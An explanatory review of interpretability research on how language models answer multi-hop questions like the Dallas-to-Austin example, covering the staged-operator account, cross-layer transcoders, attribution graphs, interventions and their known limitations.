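# Multi-step reasoning and entity recognition in language models: what attribution analysis has found

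## Multi-hop questions and the staged-operator account

A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires two or more facts in sequence. For example, answering "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Each step from one entity to another by a single relation is called a hop. The entity in the middle, which the question never names, is called the bridge entity. In this example, it is Texas.

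Language models often answer such questions immediately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It produced that word in a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network), without writing down any intermediate step. The word "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

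The network could reach "Austin" through more than one kind of computation. It might first identify Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas. Or its training text might have linked Dallas, state capitals and Austin so often that it goes straight from the question to the answer. Both produce the same word, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. Attribution analysis traces which internal parts of a model contributed to an output, and how strongly. Two other approaches are decoding, which reads from an internal state which entity it encodes, and intervention, which changes an internal state and measures the effect.

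Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, point out that if a model stores compound facts whole, correcting one underlying fact will leave the compound ones wrong. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case. After an edit that changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom, models answered the direct question correctly according to the edit but still named Washington, D.C. as the capital of his country of citizenship. Unedited models can fail in a similar way. A model can name Russia as Dostoyevsky's country and Moscow as Russia's capital, yet fail a question that combines the two facts.

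### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model that several of the studies use, has 32 layers.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions: it takes some content from the vector at one position and adds it to the vector at another. The MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron") works on each position separately, and researchers often treat it as a kind of memory, in which certain patterns in the input trigger the retrieval of associated facts. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write one layer as follows, leaving out some normalisation steps:

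$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{Attn}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Here $x^l$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $l$, one per token. Both parts only add to these vectors. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers exchange information through it. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers below. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score normally comes next.

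The additive structure makes attribution possible, because a sum can be split into its terms. It also lets Texas and Austin both be present in the same vector. Elhage and colleagues note that what one layer adds persists until another layer removes it.

The direction in which information moves matters just as much for multi-hop questions. In models of this type, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, and within one forward pass nothing moves back to a lower layer. Suppose a model first forms a representation of Texas at layer 20, but the layers that can turn Texas into Austin are around layer 10. The second hop then can't use the result of the first. If the model instead wrote out the word "Texas", that word would enter as a new token at the first layer, and every layer could work on it. Answering without written steps is harder because the whole chain has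 to fit into one forward pass.

### Notation for hops

A single fact is a triplet $(e, r, e')$ of an entity, a relation and a second entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, treat each relation as a function from entities to entities, so that a question with $k$ hops is a chain:

$$e_{i+1} = r_i(e_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, k-1$$

The question names $e_0$, the answer is $e_k$, and $e_1$ to $e_{k-1}$ are the bridge entities. In the Dallas question $k = 2$. The starting entity $e_0$ is Dallas, $r_0$ is "is in the state of", $e_1$ is Texas, $r_1$ is "has the capital", and $e_2$ is Austin. In one line:

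$$\text{has the capital}(\text{is in the state of}(\text{Dallas})) = \text{Austin}$$

A three-hop question has two bridge entities. For example, finding the capital of the country where the singer of "Superstition" was born takes one hop from the song to Stevie Wonder, a second to the United States, and a third to Washington, D.C. Many papers count entities from 1, so their $e_2$ is $e_1$ in this notation.

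English tends to put the relations in the reverse order of the hops. In the Dallas prompt, "capital" comes first although it is the last relation to apply, and both "capital" and "state" come before "Dallas". Attention can therefore bring both relations to the "Dallas" position by the time the network processes that token.

Treating a relation as a function also assumes that it has one value for each entity, which holds for capitals but not for siblings. Yang and colleagues used only facts with a single correct object or one that is clearly the best known.

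So far the chain describes how the facts fit together, but a model need not follow it. For example, a model that had learned "is in the state with the capital" as one compound relation could go from Dallas to Austin in a single step.

### The staged-operator account

The staged-operator account holds that the model does follow the chain: it applies each relation by its own function, in its own layers, in hop order. The name is a descriptive one. The literature speaks of hop-aligned circuits, and the nearest published version is what Liu and colleagues call the "hop-aligned circuits hypothesis":

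$$e_{i+1} = F_i(e_i, r_i), \qquad i = 0, \dots, k-1$$

Each $F_i$ is a computation inside the model, and a subset of the layers carries it out. For the Dallas question this gives

$$F_1(F_0(\text{Dallas}, \text{is in the state of}), \text{has the capital}) = \text{Austin}$$

with $F_0$ in lower layers than $F_1$. Liu and colleagues state the hypothesis in order to argue against it, but their wording is fair to its supporters. Yao and colleagues had already written nearly the same nested formula in its defence, and they add where in the prompt each step should happen. Early layers form the bridge entity at the last token of the phrase that describes it, which in the Dallas prompt is "Dallas" itself. Middle layers carry the bridge entity and the second relation to the final token of the prompt. Later layers combine the two there and produce the answer.

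The word "operator" refers to the function of the entity alone that $F_1$ becomes when the relation $r_1$ is held fixed. With $r_1$ set to "has the capital", this function should turn Texas into Austin and California into Sacramento by the same means. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step to reach Austin, because a model could do that and still have a separate memorised link for every state.

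The formula also leaves open whether the machinery that applies "has the capital" as a second hop is the same machinery that applies it in a one-hop question, because it numbers the functions by hop. The machinery can differ. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts and found stages much like those in the formula, with the bridge entity formed by about layer 5 and the second hop applied above it. The network learned every individual fact but failed on two-hop questions whose second fact had appeared in training only on its own. Their explanation is that for a lone fact the lower layers already produce the answer and the upper layers only pass it to the output, so the upper layers never learn to apply that relation to that entity. A staged model can therefore answer both halves of the Dostoyevsky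 question separately and still fail the full question, so such failures do not refute the account.

### Four predictions

The account yields four predictions that experiments can check.

1. The model represents the bridge entity, and the answer depends on that representation. Both halves are necessary, since Texas might be present as a mere association of Dallas and have no effect on the answer. Yang and colleagues tested the halves separately in LLaMA-2 models, with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether the internal signal for Stevie Wonder grew when the prompt described him instead of someone else. They also checked whether strengthening that signal brought the model's output closer to what it gives when the prompt names him outright. The first happened in about 70% of cases and the second in about 60%. Both happened together in about 40%,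 where chance would give 25%. The prediction fails for a question if researchers can remove or replace the representation of Texas and the model still answers "Austin". Failing to find Texas at all is weaker evidence, because the decoding tool may have missed it.

2. The model resolves the hops in order of depth. Texas should become readable at a lower layer than Austin, and in longer chains $e_1$, $e_2$ and so on should appear at successively higher layers. The comparison is fair even when the entities appear at different token positions, because information cannot move back down. An answer that becomes readable before its bridge entity is evidence against the account, and Liu and colleagues report such reversals in questions of more than two hops. A reversal does need some interpretation. It could mean that the model reached the answer by another route, or only that the tool picked up a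 loose association which the model never used.

3. The function for a relation also works on an entity that researchers put in by intervention. If they replace Texas with California inside the model, the output should become "Sacramento", and Lindsey and colleagues report exactly that result. Yao and colleagues ran a larger test on the final token of prompts such as "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". Putting China in place of France should yield the renminbi. Swaps of this kind gave the expected answer 85% of the time in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 97% of the time in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Swapping the relation, so that the same prompt yields the capital, worked only 56% and 55% of the time. The prediction fails if the output stays as it was or changes to something unrelated to the new entity. Successes need checking too. An internal state copied from a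 prompt about Oakland may already contain traces of Sacramento, and then the intervention has supplied the answer instead of an input for the function to work on.

4. Shortcuts carry little weight. A shortcut is a route from the first entity to the answer that does not pass through the bridge entity. The formula has no term for one: everything that Dallas contributes to the choice of "Austin" should go through Texas. A strong direct influence of Dallas on the answer would count against this, and so would correct answers that survive the removal of the first fact. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed the knowledge needed for the first hop.

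The predictions are not fully independent. If the model computes the answer from its representation of Texas, that representation must form before the layers that use it, so some ordering by depth follows. The second prediction adds that no readable answer appears earlier by another path, and that the layers for different hops form separate stages.

The fourth is the hardest to settle, because "little weight" is a matter of degree. Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut in the Dallas case. This shows that the staged route exists but only partly describes how the model arrives at "Austin". How much it leaves out depends on how much each route contributes, which may differ from one question to the next.

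Researchers also differ in what they mean by "shortcut". Liu and colleagues use the word for cases where a model answers a multi-hop question correctly but fails one of the single-hop questions inside it. This is a useful symptom, but a model may also take a shortcut when it has learned each of the separate facts, and a test based only on answers would not detect that. One remedy is to fine-tune models on invented facts that no ordinary text could have linked, as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) does, so that neither memorisation nor a shortcut can explain a correct answer.

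### Rival accounts

There are three main alternatives to the staged-operator account. The simplest is that the model has memorised the whole question as one fact, so that "the capital of the state containing Dallas" leads to Austin as directly as "the capital of Texas" does. The second is that separate clues add up. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) showed that, for one-hop facts, the subject and the relation each raise the scores of many candidate answers, and the correct one has the highest total. Liu and colleagues propose a third, in which shallow layers recall many related entities, including those from late in the chain, and deeper attention layers then select the answer.

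The four predictions do not separate these accounts equally well. Pure memorisation conflicts with the first and third, since a model that never uses Texas as an intermediate step should not change its answer when Texas is swapped for California. Broad recall followed by selection conflicts mainly with the second. Adding up is harder to rule out because it can also explain a successful swap. If a representation of California raises the scores of Californian places, and "capital" raises the scores of all capitals, then Sacramento has the highest total even if the model applies no function to California. Distinguishing adding up from applying a function requires experiments on how the relation acts across many entities.

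Yang and colleagues expect a model's predictions to draw on several routes at once, from simple co-occurrence of words to real multi-hop reasoning. Their results varied greatly with the type of question. For up to 23% of the relation pairings they tested, they found strong evidence of the two-step route in more than 80% of the prompts. Across all pairings, the evidence for the second hop was only moderate.

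## How attribution graphs are built and what they can miss

To trace how a model arrives at "Austin", researchers need parts of the model whose roles they can name. Many neurons, the individual units of the MLP layers, respond to several unrelated concepts. This is likely due in part to superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers can still trace through raw neurons, but the results are harder to interpret.

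Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a way around this in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a more interpretable substitute for the MLP layers, insert it into the model, and work out how its parts influence one another on a single prompt. The resulting diagram is an attribution graph. They apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model. Their paper is the methods companion to the one with the Dallas example.

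### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The substitute is a type of transcoder, a network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. It has a very large number of units, called features. Only a few are active at a time, and an active feature often corresponds to one recognisable concept. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to analyse circuits that run through MLP layers. An older tool, the sparse autoencoder, also finds features, but it only reconstructs a state from itself. It can show which concepts are present in a state, but it doesn't imitate the computation that leads from one state to the next, as a transcoder does.

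A standard transcoder covers one layer. In the cross-layer version that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. Let $x^{l,\text{mid}}$ be the vector that the MLP of layer $l$ reads at some token position. The activations of the features at that layer are

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l,\text{mid}}\right)$$

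Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}^{l}$ belongs to one feature and determines which pattern in the residual stream activates it. The function JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values as they are. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output then adds up contributions from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, a^{l'}$$

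The decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}$ contains, for each feature of layer $l'$, the vector that feature adds to the output of layer $l$. A feature in layer 3 of an 18-layer model therefore has up to 16 such vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 18.

Training minimises the sum of two quantities. One is the squared difference between the estimate and the real MLP output $y^l$, over all $L$ layers. The other is a penalty on activity:

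$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{l} - y^{l} \right\|^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \,\left\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}\right\|\, a_i^{l}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{l}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined into one vector. Because tanh levels off at 1, a clearly active feature adds about $\lambda$ to the penalty however strongly it activates. The penalty is therefore roughly proportional to the number of active features, which pushes the transcoder to use few features for each token.

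The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on a single H100 chip.

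Letting features write across layers reduces repetition. In many models, including the 18-layer one, the residual stream grows in magnitude with depth, so a layer has to amplify older information again to keep it from fading relative to the rest. With a separate transcoder for each layer, this produces long chains of near-identical features that activate one another. A single cross-layer feature can represent the whole chain.

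### From the transcoder to a model of one prompt

Replacing the real MLP outputs with the estimates $\hat{y}^l$ turns the original network into a replacement model, which is only a rough copy. In the 18-layer case, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of text samples. To leave out trivial cases, the set included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Errors compound across layers because small errors in one layer change the next layer's input.

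For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which corrects these errors. They first run the original model on the prompt and record what happens inside it. They then make three changes to the replacement model:

- They fix the attention patterns at the recorded values. An attention pattern is the set of numbers that determine how much each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) draws from each earlier position.
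- They fix the normalisation denominators. Before each part of a layer, the model divides the vector by a measure of its own size, and this divisor now becomes a constant.
- At every layer and position they add the difference between the real MLP output and the estimate, $y^l - \hat{y}^l$, as a constant. In the graph this difference is an error node.

The local model's activations and output now match those of the original model exactly, but they would match with any transcoder, however poor, because the error nodes make up the difference. Agreement on the prompt is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and may depart from it further away. Researchers can learn more by perturbing both models and comparing how they respond.

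### Edge weights and the reason for freezing

A graph has four kinds of node: active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (their initial vectors), error nodes, and candidate output tokens. Each edge represents the direct effect of one node on a later one.

For such effects to have a definite size, they must add up. If a quantity is 12 because 9 and 3 were added, three quarters of it came from the 9. If it is 12 because 4 and 3 were multiplied, there is no unique answer to how much came from the 4. A normal transformer is full of interactions of the second kind, and freezing removes them from the paths between features. In simplified form, the output of an attention head at position $q$ is

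$$\sum_{p \le q} \alpha_{qp}\, W_{OV}\, x_p$$

where $x_p$ is the vector at position $p$, $W_{OV}$ is a fixed matrix and $\alpha_{qp}$ is the attention paid from $q$ to $p$. Normally $\alpha_{qp}$ itself depends on the vectors, so doubling part of $x_p$ could change the output in complicated ways. Once $\alpha_{qp}$ is a constant, doubling a part of $x_p$ doubles that part's contribution. The same holds for the division in the normalisation step. The original MLP layers are no longer in the way either, because the transcoder has replaced them. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature.

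The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{l_s \le l < l_t} \left(d_s^{\,l}\right)^{\top} J_{l}\; e_t$$

The vector $d_s^{\,l}$ is what feature $s$ writes to layer $l$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of feature $t$. The matrix $J_l$ is a Jacobian, computed with all nonlinear parts frozen, that maps a change at the source's position in layer $l$ to the resulting change at the target's position in layer $l_t$. It sums over every route through the frozen attention heads and the residual stream. A direct edge may therefore span many layers and pass through several attention heads, since "direct" means only that no other feature lies in between.

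For each feature, the incoming edges sum to its value before the threshold:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

This equation is what entitles researchers to say that a certain share of a feature's activity came from a certain source.

### A worked example

The following graph uses invented numbers and only four features, and it ignores the thresholds. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature. The edge is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, and with no other inputs "Texas" has an activation of 1.2. A later feature, "say Austin", raises the score of the token "Austin". It has three inputs:

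| Source | Contribution to "say Austin" | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 50% |
| "say a capital" | 0.4 | 33% |
| "Dallas", directly | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | 17% |
| Total | 1.2 | 100% |

"Dallas" contributes 0.8 in total, 0.2 directly and 0.6 through "Texas", so three quarters of its contribution passes through the bridge entity. If the staged-operator account were complete, the direct edge would be zero.

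In this example, if researchers set "Texas" to zero, "say Austin" should fall from 1.2 to 0.6. If they set "Texas" to the negative of its original value, "say Austin" should fall to $-0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 0$.

### Scores, pruning and supernodes

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers need a measure of which nodes matter. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ now denotes the matrix of these scaled edges, the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length is

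$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the invented graph, "Dallas" influences "say Austin" by $1/6$ through the direct edge and by $1 \times 1/2$ through "Texas", for a total of $2/3$.

Two scores then measure how much of a graph remains unexplained. The replacement score is the influence on the output from the prompt's tokens, divided by the combined influence from tokens and error nodes. Only paths that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt raise this score. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with more influential nodes given more weight.

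Suppose that, in the invented graph, half of the input to "say a capital" comes from the word "capital" and half from an error node. The error node then supplies $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$ of the influence on "say Austin", so the replacement score is $5/6$, or about 0.83. The completeness score, averaged over the four features, is about 0.93 because the other three receive no input from error nodes. Real graphs score lower. The 18-layer model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and its graph for this prompt had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With per-layer transcoders, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37, respectively.

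Pruning keeps the most influential nodes, by default those that together account for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then removes weak edges between them. This cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by a factor of about 500. It also lowers the graph's scores, because removed nodes count as errors. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a lenient threshold left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and a strict one left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

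Even a pruned graph often has several features with nearly the same role. In another acronym example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts, but only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Researchers merge such features by hand into a supernode, such as "Texas" in the published diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

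Some of the final diagram's simplicity therefore comes from human judgement, which can err. When the researchers studied addition, they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled several features. For example, they had labelled a feature for "6 + 9 in the last digits" as "the sum ends in 5". No such complete check exists for a "Texas" feature. One safeguard is that Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects of any intervention.

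### How interventions test a graph

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its edges are hypotheses about the original model. Researchers test them by changing a feature's activity in the original model and comparing the effects with the graph's predictions.

Intervening on a cross-layer feature is complicated because the layers it writes to can also affect each other. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, layer 2's output may have partly caused layer 3's, so adding the feature's vectors at both layers while the model runs would count part of its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute in advance what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the feature changed, and hold the outputs at these values. Above the last layer of the range, called the intervention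 layer, the model's own MLP layers run normally. The attention patterns stay at their recorded values throughout.

Under this procedure, some interventions are bound to agree with the graph. Suppose researchers suppress "Dallas" up to the layer where "Texas" is read, and "Texas" weakens. The edge between them is a fixed linear effect that the intervention applies directly, so the result has to match the graph. The graph can still be wrong about the next step. Whether weaker "Texas" features lead to weaker "say Austin" features in later layers depends on the original model's own layers, where the graph's chain may not exist. Lindsey and colleagues therefore consider effects on the model's output the most important validation. An artefact of the patching range could not explain a change in output from "Austin" to another state's capital.

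To measure agreement more generally, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence computed from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. When they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew with each further layer. The graphs therefore predict short steps better than long chains, which matters for multi-hop questions because the claim of interest is about a chain.

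Two practical choices weaken the evidence from a successful intervention. Researchers usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also often have to push features to a negative multiple of their original value, because setting them to zero has too little effect. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that features capture only part of each mechanism, so removing them leaves the rest in place. A strong push can show that "Texas" features affect the answer, but it can't show how much the answer "Austin" depended on them in the undisturbed run, so it can't test the prediction that shortcuts contribute little.

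### Limits of the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and the researchers present them as existence proofs. A graph supported by good interventions can establish that two-step reasoning happens for the Dallas prompt, but it provides little evidence about how often such reasoning happens. Measuring that would require a sample of prompts that were not chosen for the clarity of their graphs.

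Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They influence other nodes but have no inputs, so a trace that reaches one stops there. In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a scrambled-spelling request for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace the source of the refusal. Such text is very different from the transcoder's training data, so error nodes should be less of a problem for an ordinary question about a state capital. The two scores use error nodes to measure how much the graph leaves unexplained.

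An attribution graph contains only active features by default, so inactive ones are harder to notice. This matters when the crucial step is one feature suppressing another, as when a known name suppresses the features for being unable to answer. Researchers can look for the missing features by comparing two similar prompts, but they need some idea of what to compare.

*The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other groups, describes the graphs as "execution traces" of single prompts, which limits what they can show about a model's general methods. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it computes $x + y$. Similarly, a graph of the Dallas prompt can contain a step from Texas to Austin without showing whether the same mechanism would take California to Sacramento, as the staged-operator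 account requires.

One remedy is to study the transcoder's weights directly, since they are the same for all prompts. Interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share one residual stream, so many pairs have large weights between them even though they are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues restricted the analysis to features active on simple additions, most connections made sense, but they found the weights hard to interpret for broader domains.

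Addition also shows how transcoders can obscure the geometry of a model's representations. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues cites evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup-table features instead of a helix, each covering a particular combination of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9.

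Part of the reason lies in how features work. A feature's value before the threshold is a sum of its inputs, so for any four numbers

$$f(x, y) + f(z, w) = f(x, w) + f(z, y)$$

Taking the threshold as zero, if the feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore can't arise in a single step. The lookup-table features are the intermediate step, so they may be partly real.

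*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) distinguishes two ways a transcoder can fail. It may describe the right mechanism clumsily, with many separate features in place of one smooth shape, which makes the model harder to understand, though what researchers learn is still true. Or it may describe a mechanism that the model does not use, which Olah considers more serious. For relations between entities, it is hard to tell from a graph which has happened. If a model applied "has the capital" to all states by one smooth operation, a transcoder could still break it into separate features, such as Texas-to-Austin and California-to-Sacramento, and the graph would look the same as that of a model that had memorised a table of capitals.

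### Explaining attention patterns

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graphs show what information moved between positions but not why. For some prompts, this leaves out everything of interest. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

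This gap can also make it harder to distinguish between accounts of multi-hop reasoning. Liu and colleagues propose that attention selects the answer from many recalled entities. If so, a graph built with frozen attention would omit the selection and show only the path from the selected entity to the output, which could look much like a chain of reasoning steps.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to address this. Before the final scaling, an attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions: the query position $q$, which receives information, and the key position $k$, which may supply it. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into pairs:

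$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i} \sum_{j} a_i\, a_j' \left(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j'$ are the activations of features at the two positions, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are their vectors, and $W_{QK}$ is a fixed matrix of the head. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the attention score. Kamath and colleagues also compute how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph to find which heads to examine.

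For the "Sally" prompt, researchers found that the relevant heads favour names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When they removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the information these heads used to choose where to attend, the model began to predict other typical aunt names.

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked to reply yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" The researchers expected it to retrieve the banana's colour and then compare it with the word in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that retrieval. Instead, some attention heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and others when it clashed. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in these heads' inputs was enough to flip the answer to "No". A question that seems to need an intermediate result may therefore not need one if attention can check the match directly.

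The extension has drawbacks. Exponentially many routes through chains of attention heads connect two distant features, so Kamath and colleagues place features at every layer to break the routes into single steps. These features come from sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear. The attributions may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. The method explains a head's score for a position, but explaining why that position received more attention than the others takes manual work.

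### Whether cross-layer features can hide a step

A transcoder may match every MLP output while computing it differently from the MLP. Olah built a minimal case in which a transcoder learns to imitate a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate. When one repeated data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a special feature for that point, although the layer treats it like any other. The sparsity penalty encourages this because activating the special feature incurs a smaller penalty than activating the three ordinary features the point would otherwise use. Adding a penalty for differences in how the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input largely removed the special feature. Olah calls these results preliminary.

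He also points out that each transcoder layer has to reproduce the real state of the model after a single nonlinear step, which leaves limited room for a different algorithm. This safeguard is weaker in a cross-layer transcoder. The estimate for layer 15, for example, has to be correct, but it may come entirely from features that read the residual stream at layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example in the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built with per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row. In the same graph, "Copenhagen" features activated a "Denmark" feature, after which features for the city and the country kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer graph reduced the row to features of layer 1 and did not show the city and country features reinforcing each other. If this interaction occurs in the original model, the cross-layer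 graph misrepresents a hop.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the problem is systematic. In a small Boolean network whose true mechanism was known, cross-layer transcoders could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits, which gave the correct output but lost the intermediate steps. The paper traces the incentive to common sparsity penalties, and the loss used by Ameisen and colleagues shows how it arises. If one early feature writes vectors of length $d$ to each of $n$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{n}\,d$, so for weak activity the penalty grows with $\sqrt{n}$. Separate features in each of the $n$ layers would incur $n$ times the penalty of one. With four layers, the early feature therefore incurs half the penalty of separate features when activity is weak, and about a quarter when activity is strong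 and tanh has levelled off. If an early feature can predict what a later layer will produce, letting it write there adds less to the penalty than adding a feature for the later step.

For the Dallas question, this bias would make shortcuts look stronger than they are. An early "Dallas" feature could write part of what the model actually derives from Texas, which would give the graph a large direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin". Such an edge is therefore weak evidence against the staged-operator account. A "Texas" step in a cross-layer graph deserves somewhat more trust, because it appears despite a penalty that favours leaving it out.

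The replacement scores described earlier do not show whether a transcoder skips steps in the model's computation. The joint report by Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally achieve better replacement scores than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters. But a shorter path has fewer places where an error node can enter, so a transcoder may score better because it skips steps.

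Building both kinds of graph for the same prompt can expose disagreements between them. The paper on unfaithful circuits gives preliminary evidence that such disagreements occur in real language models, and that the two explanations of the same behaviour sometimes differ sharply. Comparing the graphs doesn't show which one is right. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, the two kinds of transcoder were about equally good at predicting the direction in which a disturbance changes the original model. If the graphs disagree about whether the model goes through Texas, researchers therefore have to intervene on the original model and observe what it answers.

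## Attribution graphs of multi-step questions in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues use the Dallas question as the opening example in their March 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an attribution graph, suppressed groups of features one at a time, and then replaced the features for Texas with features for other places. They conclude that the model takes two steps and also uses a shortcut in parallel. The study also covers other questions that need an intermediate result, including medical questions where that result is an unstated diagnosis.

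### The graph for the Dallas question

The simplified graph has six supernodes. Three of them, "Dallas", "state" and "capital", correspond to words in the prompt. Four of the features in the "capital" supernode respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", but another also responds to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another to words for a capital city in several languages, such as the Turkish "başkenti".

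The "Texas" group contains features for various Texan topics, none specific to one city. One responds to text about law and government in Texas. The researchers grouped these features because they all represent the state itself in this prompt.

The last two groups, "say a capital" and "say Austin", consist of output features, which push the model towards particular words. One "say Austin" feature responds to text about landmarks in central Texas, but here it mainly raises the score of "Austin". The "say a capital" group includes a feature that promotes many US state capitals and another that mostly promotes country capitals.

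The graph connects these groups as follows:

- "Dallas", with some contribution from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly, without going through "Texas".

The diagram leaves out a lot, including a feature in the late layers that lowers the score of "Austin" specifically when it is the likely next word. Lindsey and colleagues, who found this feature, suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence but are unsure of their exact role.

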